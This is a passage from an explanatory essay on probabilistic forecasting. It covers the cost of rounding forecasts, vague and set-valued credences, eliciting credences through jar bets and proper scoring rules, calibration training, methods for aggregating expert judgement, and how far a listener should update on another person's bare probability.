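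Better forecasters lost more accuracy from rounding, but the huge percentages for superforecasters arise partly because very good scores are close to zero, so a small increase is a large percentage. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Moving it to the middle of the lowest of three bands, 16.7%, raises the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times as much but still excellent. Friedman and colleagues averaged the percentage changes question by question, so a few questions like this can raise the average a lot. On the median question, rounding to three bands worsened the superforecasters' scores by 55%, and rounding to the official terms worsened them by 1.7%.

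Most of the loss in accuracy came near the ends of the scale. Rounding forecasts into seven equal bands worsened superforecasters' scores by an average of 86% in the lowest and highest bands, but by only 1.8% around 50%. Across all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the score on the median question, probably because some of those forecasts were overconfident.

The researchers also estimated how many bands each person could use before finer distinctions stopped making a detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use about 11. People who had an hour's training in probability, or whom the project had assigned to a team, could use more bands than others of similar skill. Education, numeracy and style of thinking made little difference. People who had answered more questions could also use more bands, though this may be because smaller losses are easier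 to detect in a longer record.

These results suggest that an untrained forecaster loses very little by using the seven official terms, provided that readers interpret them as intended, which they often don't. The results are weaker evidence about forecasts like the jobs claim, because the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and nobody knows whether people can draw equally fine distinctions about 2030.

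### Does "54%" mean anything?

Suppose someone relying only on common sense says that a friend's new café has a 54% chance of lasting two years. A sceptic will answer that common sense can only support a chance of about even, and that the 4 adds no information. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, raises this kind of doubt about much coarser distinctions. In a passage that Friedman and colleagues quote, he asks how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance except in conviction, and says that the analyst is relying on gut feeling.

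Lewis accepts that even superforecasters probably can't reliably tell 42% from 43%. He argues that an unreliable distinction can still be informative, so that things people call 43% likely happen slightly more often than things they call 42% likely. If a study finds no loss of accuracy from rounding mediocre forecasts, he thinks the loss was most likely too small to detect. People may also reach an unrounded figure by averaging two rounder ones. Someone torn between 50% and 60% for the café, who favours 50% by six to four, gets 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 60% = 54% without having any sense of how 54% differs from 53%.

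Saying 54% commits the speaker to buying a bet on the café that pays $1 if the price is 53 cents, and refusing it at 55. But the extra digit makes very little difference here. If claims like this one come true 54% of the time, saying 50% instead adds only 0.0016 (0.04²) to the speaker's average Brier score. It would take about 600 independent claims to show with reasonable confidence that one person's 54% claims come true more than half the time, and hardly anybody makes that many.

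A difference of four percentage points matters much more near zero. A 5% risk is five times a 1% risk, and a speaker who rounds both to "about zero" hides a difference that could determine whether the risk is worth insuring against.

### Credences without a single value

Lewis and Lowenthal disagree about whether a precise number is worth stating. Some philosophers doubt that the speaker has one. In *Vague Credence*, Lyon (2015) observes that someone who gives an 80% chance of rain tomorrow will struggle to explain why it isn't 79% or 81%. He draws on the philosopher Isaac Levi to distinguish two possible reasons. The person may have an exact credence but be unable to read it off, as a cheap scale can't give the exact mass of a marble, or the credence itself may have no exact value, just as a cloud has no exact edge.

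The second possibility need not be a failing. Lyon describes an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the other 70 are red or blue in an unknown proportion. The credence that a random ball is black should be 30%. For blue, the evidence only rules out anything above 70%. Some philosophers think a person may then choose any credence from 0% to 70%. Others think any choice would be arbitrary, and that a rational person's credence is the whole range, which they represent with a set of probabilities rather than a single one.

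Someone who prefers single numbers could treat red and blue alike and answer 35%, which is also the right answer for an urn known to hold exactly 35 blue balls. They would say the two credences are equal and differ only in resilience, since a few draws would change the first but not the second. Defenders of sets think the credences themselves differ.

A person who holds a set of probabilities updates each one by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 turns 30% into 63% and 50% into 80%, so a range of 30–50% becomes 63–80%. More evidence can also widen a range. In one of Lyon's examples, a trusted friend says that the urn holds between 30 and 60 blue balls, which narrows the range to 30–60%. A more trusted friend then reveals that the first was lying, and the range returns to roughly 0–70%, even though the person now has more evidence in Keynes's sense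 than at the start.

Sets of credences cause trouble for someone who knows nothing at all. The natural range for complete ignorance is 0–100%, but a person who starts with that range can never narrow it. For example, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a credence of 0.25% to about 1%, but it also raises some smaller credence to 0.25%, so the range still extends down to 0%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard gives the case of an urn in which every marble may be green. However many green marbles the person draws, the range for that hypothesis stays at 0–100%. Starting at 1–99% would allow learning, but the choice of 1% would be as arbitrary as the exact numbers that the range was meant to avoid.

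Lyon replies that single numbers and ranges are both imperfect models of something vague. If the urn holds "about 30" black balls, we can't derive an exact upper limit for blue, so a range with sharp ends is also too precise. He represents his credence in rain with a Beta(21,6) curve, which peaks at 80% and falls gradually on both sides. Unlike Tom's curve, which shows how likely Tom thinks each success rate is, Lyon's shows how fully each number belongs to his credence. He insists that it is not a probability of a probability. He also suggests that a person with no evidence at all should have no credence for any model to represent.

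### What "30 to 50%" can mean

A speaker who gives the jobs claim "30 to 50%" could have any of these views in mind.

| View | What the speaker means | Is there a single credence? |
|---|---|---|
| Low resilience | More thought would probably leave me somewhere between 30% and 50% | Yes |
| Poor introspection | My credence is in there somewhere, but I can't say where | Yes |
| Set of probabilities | The evidence doesn't favour one value, and my credence is the whole range | No |
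| Vague credence | My credence has no exact value, and 30% and 50% are its rough edges | No |

The range may also reflect vagueness in the claim, if the speaker would give 30% to a strict reading and 50% to a looser one. Or the speaker may be undecided between two theories of the labour market that imply 30% and 50%. A commenter on Lewis's post argued that such a speaker should average the two figures. Someone who gives the first theory 60% and the second 40% would then have a credence of 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38%, and the range would add no information.

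Another commenter asked how anyone could justify weights of exactly 60% and 40%, since the weights need reasons too and those reasons eventually run out. This commenter preferred decisions that turn out well from all the reasonable starting points. A third commenter replied that everyone starts from assumptions, but some are plainly worse than others. For instance, nobody should give humanity a 50% chance of dying out in the next ten seconds just because there are two possible outcomes.

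The philosopher Adam Elga gives another argument for single numbers, based on betting. Suppose a stranger offers two bets on the jobs claim. The first costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the claim is true. The second costs 55 cents and pays $1 if it is false. Buying both costs 95 cents and is certain to pay $1. Anyone with a single credence will want at least one of the bets, since the first is attractive above 40% and the second below 45%. But a cautious person with a range of 30–50% may refuse the first because it loses money at 30% and the second because it loses money at 50%, and so miss a certain profit of five cents.

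The person could avoid this by betting as if their credence were the midpoint, 40%. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a summary of Elga's argument, explains why he thinks this would defeat the purpose of having a range. People adopted ranges because the evidence didn't determine an exact number, but under the midpoint rule it determines exact betting odds. Levi instead allows a rational person to refuse both bets. This is less strange if each refusal is reasonable when it is made, but it is hard to defend when the person sees both offers together.

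Ranges can be useful even if Elga is right. Lyon asked 350 people recruited online to forecast 30 events, giving a lowest probability, a highest probability and a best guess for each. When he pooled the best guesses and gave more weight to people with narrower ranges, the Brier score was on average 7.6% better than with equal weights, so people with narrower ranges tended to be more accurate. When he used the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses, the improvement was 4.8%. This was a single experiment on short-term questions, and it doesn't settle whether credences are really ranges, since a narrow range could just as well be a sign of resilience.

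A listener has reason to ask for both the probability and how much it might change. If the speaker answers "38%, but the next jobs report could easily take me to 50%", the listener can use 38% in today's calculation and wait for the report before making any decision that would be different at 50%.

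## Drawing out a calibrated number

Many speakers have no number ready. Suppose the student asks a friend, Maya, whether American office employment will be at least 10% lower in December 2030 than in December 2026, and they agree on which sectors and statistics will settle the question. Maya says, "I think so." Her credence could be 55% or 95%, and she may not know which.

### Choosing between a claim and a jar

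The student can narrow it down with a series of imaginary choices. In each one, Maya can either bet on the claim and get $100 if employment falls that far, or draw a marble from a jar of 100 and get $100 if it is marked "win". Both bets pay out in early 2031. The student changes the number of winning marbles until Maya can't choose between the bets.

| Winning marbles out of 100 | Maya prefers | Her credence in the claim |
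|---|---|---|
| 50 | The claim | Above 50% |
| 90 | The jar | Below 90% |
| 70 | The jar | Below 70% |
| 60 | The claim | Above 60% |
| 65 | The jar | Below 65% |
| 62 | Neither | About 62% |

Because both bets offer the same prize at the same time, Maya's choices don't depend on how badly she needs $100 or how much she minds waiting for it.

Critch's version in *Credence* starts just above 50% and adds winning marbles gradually. Jumping between high and low numbers is quicker and makes Maya less likely to settle too near the starting point. Critch suggests that people who find betting uncomfortable imagine that nobody will know about the bet, or that the winnings will go to charity.

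The student can check the answer by reversing the bet. If Maya's credence is 62%, she should have no preference between winning $100 if the claim fails and drawing for $100 from a jar with 38 winning marbles out of 100. If she would much rather bet on failure, she thinks failure is more than 38% likely, which contradicts her first answer.

The student can use the same kind of choice to learn what Maya thinks about falls of other sizes, either by naming a fall and varying the jar or by keeping the jar at 50 winning marbles and varying the fall. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment. Naming the value and asking for its probability was slightly more accurate and slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

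The student could also use real money. *Explaining the BDM* describes a procedure economists use for this, named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Maya names the number of winning marbles, out of 100, that would make her indifferent between drawing from the jar and betting on the claim. The student then picks a number from 1 to 100 at random. If it is higher than hers, she draws from a jar with that many winning marbles. Otherwise she bets on the claim. She does best by answering truthfully. Suppose she is 62% sure. If she says 50 and the random number is 55, she draws from the jar with a 55% chance of winning, when the claim would have given her 62%. If she says 80 and the number is 70, she bets on the claim with a 62% chance, when the jar would have given her 70%.

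### Proper scoring rules

Betting is slow when someone has to give probabilities for dozens of claims. A scoring rule needs only a number for each claim and, later, the outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their real credence.

The Brier score is strictly proper. Suppose someone believes a claim is 70% likely. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, which is worse. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, compares the Brier score with two alternatives. The absolute score is the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, and the log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better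 for all three.

| Score | Expected score for saying 70% | For saying 90% | For saying 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Brier | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Log | 0.61 | 0.76 | Infinite |

The absolute score rewards this person for claiming to be certain. The Brier and log scores reward honesty and differ mainly in how they treat extreme errors. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a Brier score of 0.98, barely better than the 1 they would get for saying 100%. The log score is 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

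Scoring rules can't give the same help to a person whose credence is a range, such as 30–50%. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that no continuous scoring rule is strictly proper for such ranges.

### Where incentives fail

Scoring rules give forecasters little incentive to be exact. If Maya says 70% when she believes 62%, her expected Brier score rises by 0.08², or 0.0064. Even if she loses $10 for every point, the exaggeration costs her only about six cents on average.

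People may also misunderstand a rule that is proper in theory. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested a version of the Brier score that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that a dislike of risk shouldn't matter. When participants had full information about the payments, more than 40% of their reports were false, and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. The false reports were too cautious, with probabilities pulled towards the centre. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numerical details. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the centre by reanalysing the original data, so it doesn't show that the effect would appear in a new group of people. The student should therefore tell Maya that she will do best by reporting honestly, and leave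 out the formula unless she asks.

A contest with one winner gives players who are behind a reason to exaggerate, as in MacKay's football tournament, but it can do the same to forecasters who start level. Suppose ten forecasters all think an event is 70% likely, and the best score on that single question wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If all ten say 70%, each has a 10% chance of winning. But if one of them says 71%, that person wins outright if the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 70%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) describes a model in which forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Status can have the same effect as money. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) points out that forecasters can earn "Superforecaster" status by finishing in the top 2% on Good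 Judgment Open with over 100 predictions, and that trying to finish in the top 2% differs from trying to be as accurate as possible. The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Concern for their reputation can also make people too cautious. Kelly and Mandel note in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* that analysts may water down their assessments to avoid blame.

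A forecaster with a perfect calibration record can still manipulate people. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, show that an expert can sometimes gain by blending forecasts without failing a calibration test. Suppose an adviser earns a commission on the $7,000 qualification, which students buy only if the adviser puts the chance of a collapse in their profession above 70%. The adviser is 90% sure of a collapse in half of the professions and 60% sure in the rest. An honest adviser sells only to students in the first half. An adviser who says 75% about every profession sells to everyone, and if the original credences were calibrated, 75% of the predicted collapses will happen. The average Brier score worsens from 0.165 to 0.1875, but a student who checks only calibration won't notice the blending.

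Claims that resolve late or never are harder still. One reason, examined in *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026), is that people care when a reward arrives. Suppose a forecaster is 70% sure that an event will happen within four years and expects it to happen soon if it does. The reward for a correct "yes" would then come early, while the reward for a correct "no" would come only at the deadline. If the forecaster values the late reward at 80% of the early one, they maximise their expected Brier reward by reporting 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 74%.

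If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to collect a reward for predicting it correctly. A forecaster who cares only about the money should therefore say 0%, whatever they believe. Ezra Karger and colleagues have proposed rewarding people for predicting what another group of careful forecasters will say. That gives people a reason to think hard now, but it rewards accuracy only if the other group is accurate.

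### What improves calibration

The jar showed what Maya believes, but neither it nor a reward for honesty makes 62% a good estimate. Researchers have tried many ways to improve people's probability estimates. They often report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

The best-known evidence for training comes from the Good Judgment Project. Each year it randomly assigned some volunteers to training of up to an hour and others to none. The training covered base rates (how often similar things have happened), averaging several estimates, and common biases. Among people who answered more than 30 questions, those trained in probability had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than the untrained over the four years. Mellers et al. report that training, working in teams,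 and grouping the best forecasters together each improved both calibration and the ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Part of the gain from training may have come from effort, because the project averaged scores over every day a question was open, which favours people who update often. In the third year, trained forecasters made 4.27 forecasts per question and the untrained made 1.90.

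A later analysis of the same tournament found a much smaller benefit from training. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 214 trained and 199 untrained newcomers from the tournament's last three years and found almost identical accuracy (*d* = 0.01). With groups of that size, the true effect could plausibly be about 0.2 in either direction. The training did change how people reasoned, since their written explanations used more statistics and facts. The two analyses used different samples and measures, so the newer one doesn't refute the older, but it suggests that an hour's training does little for some newcomers.

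Results elsewhere are also mixed. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that in a later tournament, people who received about 30 minutes of training did better than people who read popular articles about forecasting (*d* = 0.56). In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football, and less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced their overconfidence.

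Feedback may improve calibration, but the experimental evidence is mixed. Kelly and Mandel note that weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players, who all get prompt feedback, are very well calibrated. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that telling people how their confidence compared with their accuracy reduced overconfidence, while teaching them about the subject helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. But in two experiments reported in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025), 610 and 871 participants judged which of two cities had the larger population. Calibration did not improve among those who learned only whether each answer was right, or among those who also saw a score after each answer and a regular summary of their over- or underconfidence.

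When training helps, it may work only by making people less confident. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. The course taught a version of the jar comparison and gave repeated feedback. The analysts began overconfident when giving ranges they were 90% sure contained a city's population, and they improved greatly (*d* = 1.05). But they began underconfident when rating their confidence in true-or-false statements, and they became more so (*d* = 0.37). Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The study had no control group, so practice may explain some of the changes, but practice alone wouldn't obviously make people worse on the second task.

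*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, yet nearly half of the probabilities they gave were 10% or below or 90% or above. They then practised with an AI system that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked without it. Among those who had seen cautious probabilities from the AI, calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where zero is perfect. Calibration did not improve among those who had seen probabilities that matched the AI's real accuracy, or only its yes-or-no answers. Seeing cautious probabilities made people's answers less extreme, but it didn't clearly make them better than the other groups at recognising cancerous cells.

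It is safer for the student to look for specific reasons to change Maya's number than to just tell her to be less confident, which would help only if she is overconfident.

*Base rates.* In the Good Judgment Project's last year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on comparison with similar past cases were more accurate. This is only a correlation, since better forecasters may also be more likely to make such comparisons. Suppose Maya looks back over 40 four-year periods and finds that office employment fell by a tenth in only one, which gives odds of 1 to 39. To reach 62%, or odds of about 1.6 to 1, she needs evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of about 64. She judges that what she has read justifies a ratio of about 20, which gives odds of 20 to 39, or 34%. The periods overlap, so the base rate is rough, but it shows how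 strong her evidence would have to be to support 62%.

*Splitting the question.* Maya might think that a serious recession before the end of 2030 is 35% likely, and that a 10% fall is 60% likely with a recession and 30% likely without one. Her answer should be 0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 30% = 40.5%. The evidence for this technique is weak. Max Henrion and colleagues found in 1993 that people's estimates were no more accurate or better calibrated when they split a question than when they answered it directly. Splitting can make an estimate worse if someone lists only the steps on one path to an outcome. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, which is too low if success at one step makes the next more likely or if the outcome could come about in another way. Splitting is mainly useful for exposing a conflict, such as the one between Maya's 40.5% and her original 62%, which she then has to resolve.

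*Considering the opposite.* Maya can imagine that it is 2031 and the claim has failed, then explain why. Perhaps firms stopped hiring but kept their staff, or cheaper services brought in more customers. In a 1980 experiment by Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, people who wrote a reason their answer might be wrong became somewhat better calibrated, while those who wrote only a supporting reason did not. Kelly and Mandel add that later tests of similar techniques have found little support for them. The exercise tends to lower confidence even in someone who was already underconfident, so Maya should also look for reasons her doubts might be wrong.

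*Explaining the reasoning.* In a 1987 experiment, Philip Tetlock and Jae Il Kim asked people to predict how strangers had answered a personality questionnaire. People who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate and less overconfident. Those who learned this only after reading the evidence gained no such benefit. Too much pressure to justify judgements may make people underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found that over 1,500 intelligence forecasts were well calibrated overall. The remaining errors were mostly underconfidence, which Kelly and Mandel report was greatest where analysts were probably under the most pressure to justify their judgements.

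Maya settles on 40%. Maya can't yet know whether it is a better forecast than 62%, but can now say which facts and assumptions it depends on.

### Asking a group of experts

A government department planning retraining for office workers would probably want more than one person's view. Just putting experts in a room lets the most senior or talkative person dominate. Three well-known methods are meant to prevent this.

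The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, keeps the experts apart. Each expert sends an estimate and reasons to a coordinator, who sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing much or the agreed number of rounds is complete. The coordinator usually reports the median. If the final estimates are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%, the median is 30%, and the expert at 90% hardly affects it. Delphi suits large or scattered groups, and groups in which junior members might not contradict senior ones. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups usually did better than both ordinary discussion and a simple average of first estimates, but did not consistently do better than other structured methods. People may also move towards the middle just because others are there.

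IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first research the question alone and privately give a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible probability and a best guess. They then see and discuss one another's answers with a facilitator, who makes sure that everyone interprets the question in the same way and hears the evidence on both sides. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these without asking the group to agree. The five estimates above average 38%. IDEA suits questions where experts hold different pieces of evidence or may be interpreting the wording differently. In the Good Judgment Project, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, which offers some support for letting people talk.

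Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by how well they do on test questions. The experts usually estimate quantities. Each might give three values for the change in office employment by 2030, which they think the true figure has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They do the same for perhaps ten or twenty related questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't, such as past changes in particular industries. On twenty such questions, a calibrated expert's ranges, from the 5% value to the 95% value, should contain about eighteen of the true values. An expert whose ranges contain only ten would get almost no weight. Among calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

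Cooke's method suits high-stakes technical questions, such as how likely a dam is to fail, where good test questions exist and there is money to prepare them. It is harder to use for AI and jobs, because someone who knows the history of office employment may have no special insight into a new technology. Researchers also disagree about how much the weights help. In 2008 Robert Clemen tested them on questions not used to set them and found no consistent advantage over equal weights. Later reviews, some by Cooke and colleagues, found an advantage in most studies.

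### Signs of a badly drawn-out number

Some errors show up before anyone knows the outcome. The simplest test is whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose the student had asked Maya about four outcomes on different days and she had given these answers.

| Office employment in December 2030 | Maya's answer | After scaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Down by a fifth or more | 20% | 16% |
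| Down by at least a tenth but less than a fifth | 35% | 28% |
| Down by less than a tenth | 40% | 32% |
| Not down | 30% | 24% |

Maya's answers add up to 125%, so the student divides each by 1.25. This lowers the chance of a fall of at least a tenth from 55%, based on her first two answers, to 44%. Showing Maya the total and letting her decide which answers to change would be even better, since one may be much worse than the others.

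Professionals make this mistake too. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, analysts judged the probabilities of competing hypotheses. Those who had just learned a standard technique for weighing hypotheses were slightly less accurate than the rest. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, and then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Training may also help with this mistake. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, found that analysts' probabilities were more consistent with one another after brief instruction in how to lay out the information in a problem.

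Another warning sign is an answer that changes when the questioner groups the options differently. People tend to spread probability too evenly over the options they see. If a form offers only "down by at least a tenth" and "not down by that much", Maya's answer for the first is likely to move towards 50%. Splitting the large fall into "10–20%", "20–30%" and "over 30%", while leaving everything else as one option, pulls her total for the same event towards 75%. If she says 40% on one form and 55% on the other, the student should point out the difference and go back to the jar.

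People tend to give too little probability to options that aren't on the form. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people should have moved all of those causes' probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. A student who asks Maya how AI might reduce office employment should therefore also ask what could happen that isn't on the list.

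Clusters at round numbers are a milder sign. If Maya answers twenty questions using only 10%, 50% and 90%, she is probably sorting them into "no", "don't know" and "yes". A second question can test this. If she gives 90% both to a fall of at least 5% and to a fall of at least 10%, or the same probability for 2028 as for 2035, her numbers are too coarse to support a decision that depends on the difference. For rare events, a jar of 10,000 marbles may work better than the jar of 100, because someone who would otherwise say "1%" can then choose between 100 winning marbles and 5.

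## How far a bare number should move a listener

Maya estimates a 40% chance that American office employment will be at least 10% lower in December 2030 than in December 2026. She tells her colleague Omar, whose own estimate was 20%, but gives him no reasons. Omar could adopt her number, move part of the way towards it or ignore it. The right choice depends on what Maya knows that he doesn't, which he can only guess from the number.

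### The case for numbers alone

Some economists think a stated probability should be enough on its own. In a passage that Econlib (2015) quotes, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", powerful enough to remove any disagreement caused by different information.

Their argument rests on a theorem about two people with a common prior, meaning they would give a claim the same probability if they had the same information. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if such people's current probabilities are common knowledge, the probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both numbers, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

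To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Maya is at 40% and Omar is at 20%. Maya's evidence might differ among the situations that their common knowledge leaves open, but she would be at 40% in all of them, so the probability of the claim across the whole set is 40%. The same reasoning about Omar makes the probability across the same set 20%, which is a contradiction.

Aumann gives an example, retold here as a card game, in which two people know each other's numbers and still disagree. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that the card is a 1 or a 4. Maya learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Omar learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 1, so Maya is at 50% and Omar, who has three cards left to consider, is at 33%. Each can work out the other's number. But Omar thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Maya wouldn't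 know whether he was at 33% or 100%, so his number is not common knowledge.

They can reach agreement by talking. Maya announces 50%. Omar learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same if the card were high. Omar announces 33%, so Maya learns that the card isn't the 4. If the card were high, she would now know it was the 3 and drop to 0%. She repeats 50% instead, so Omar infers that the card is low and moves to 50%.

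*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) proves that two people with a common prior and a finite number of possible observations will eventually agree if they keep announcing their probabilities and revising them. This may take any number of rounds, and they may repeat the same conflicting numbers in every round before the last.

Two people can agree on a probability that is less accurate than the one they would reach by sharing their evidence. Suppose Maya and Omar each toss a fair coin in private, then estimate the probability that the coins match. Each says 50% whatever they saw, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other's numbers. If Maya told Omar that her coin landed heads, he would know whether the coins match.

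Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that cases where two people agree on a probability but would change it if they shared their evidence are rare in a mathematical sense, because a tiny change usually removes them. For example, two people might each see one of two coins and estimate the chance that the coins match. If the coins are fair, both people say 50% whatever they saw. If both coins land heads 51% of the time, someone who saw heads says 51%, and someone who saw tails says 49%. When both people say 51%, each can infer that both coins landed heads and become certain of a match. But this depends on exact numbers, and people who round to the nearest five percentage points would say 50% in every case.

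### Why ordinary conversations fall short

Maya and Omar are unlikely to make such inferences about office jobs, partly because neither knows how much evidence the other has. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, in which both people start by treating every bias as equally likely, as Nadia did with the adviser's success rate. Maya has seen three heads and a tail, so she puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. Omar says 33%, which he could have reached after one toss, four tosses or more.

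| What Omar saw | Their tosses combined | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tail | 3 heads, 2 tails | 57% |
| 1 head, 3 tails | 4 heads, 4 tails | 50% |
| 2 heads, 5 tails | 5 heads, 6 tails | 46% |

Maya should lower her probability in every case, but she can't tell how far without knowing how resilient Omar's 33% is. Further rounds of announcements would in theory bring them to agreement, but most people state a number only once, and few could work out what to infer if the other person repeated the same number.

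People may also lack a common prior. Aumann observes that people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He credits John Harsanyi with the view that rational people differ only because they have different information. He doesn't consider these disagreements conclusive evidence against that view, since each person may suspect the other of systematic bias. But he thinks reconciling probabilities makes sense only as an indirect way to exchange information, not when people simply have different priors.

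Omar could trust Maya's evidence completely and still not reach her number, because they have different starting points. Maya started from a base rate of 1 to 39, and her 40% is odds of 2 to 3, so she is giving her evidence about AI a likelihood ratio of 26. Suppose Omar's 20%, or 1 to 4, is a starting point that uses no evidence about AI. If he accepted her evidence at full strength, he would reach 26 to 4, or 87%, which is more than twice her own figure, but he could not work this out from her 40% alone.

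A listener also learns little from a record of the whole exchange. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) prove that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior. The only condition is that when one person says 0% or 100%, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, two people both say 25% twice and then both jump to 75%. So Maya and Omar could still disagree after an hour and both be reasonable. The result also means that very different bodies of evidence can produce the same numbers, which weakens the case for relying on numbers alone.

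### Counting the same evidence twice

The most common practical problem is shared evidence. In an example from an online forum, one person has two arguments, A and B, which support a credence of 90%. The listener has A, B and a third argument, C, and a credence of 80%. If both started at even odds, A and B together have a likelihood ratio of 9, and C counts against the claim with a ratio of 4/9, which lowers the odds from 9:1 to 4:1.

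The speaker says only "90%", and the listener has to decide what to do with it.

| What the listener does | Resulting odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the two sets of odds | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Averages the logarithms of the odds | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Ignores the speaker's number | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The listener should stay at 80%, having already counted everything the speaker knows. Multiplying the odds counts A and B twice. Averaging the log-odds, a popular way to combine forecasts, does less harm but still moves the listener towards someone who has not heard of C. The speaker should move from 90% to 80%.

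The error grows as more people repeat the same evidence. The employer survey described earlier had a likelihood ratio of 4 and moved the commenter from 50% to 80%. If ten commenters read that survey and each write "80%", a reader who multiplies their odds together will get odds of more than a million to one from a single survey.

Ignoring another person's number is just as wrong when it rests on separate evidence. Suppose two people start at even odds and each reach 80%, one from the survey and the other from an unrelated study of office software. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. This assumes that the two pieces are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. A listener who averages the two numbers stays at 80% and leaves half of the evidence unused.

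People often share some of their evidence but not all of it. The next table shows what two people at 80% would conclude if they pooled everything, assuming both started at even odds.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence they share | Likelihood ratio of each person's own evidence | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 (no further evidence) | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 89% |
| 1 (nothing shared) | 4 | 94% |
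| 16 | 1/4 | 50% |

In the last row, both people have read the same strong argument for the claim, and each knows a different reason to doubt it. Either reason alone leaves a person at 80%, but the two together cancel the argument completely. Someone who hears only that both people say "80%" can't tell which row applies.

### A model of what explanations add

*Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models this problem mathematically. Forecasters with a common prior report on a yes-or-no question one after another, and each sees all the earlier reports. Each forecaster has separate pieces of information, some of which other forecasters also have. A report gives either a probability alone or a probability with a rationale that shows the information behind it.

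Rationales let each newcomer separate an earlier forecaster's new evidence from what someone had already reported, and update only on the new part. In the example with A, B and C, the listener would find nothing new in the speaker's rationale and stay at 80%. The speaker would find C in the listener's rationale and also move down to 80%.

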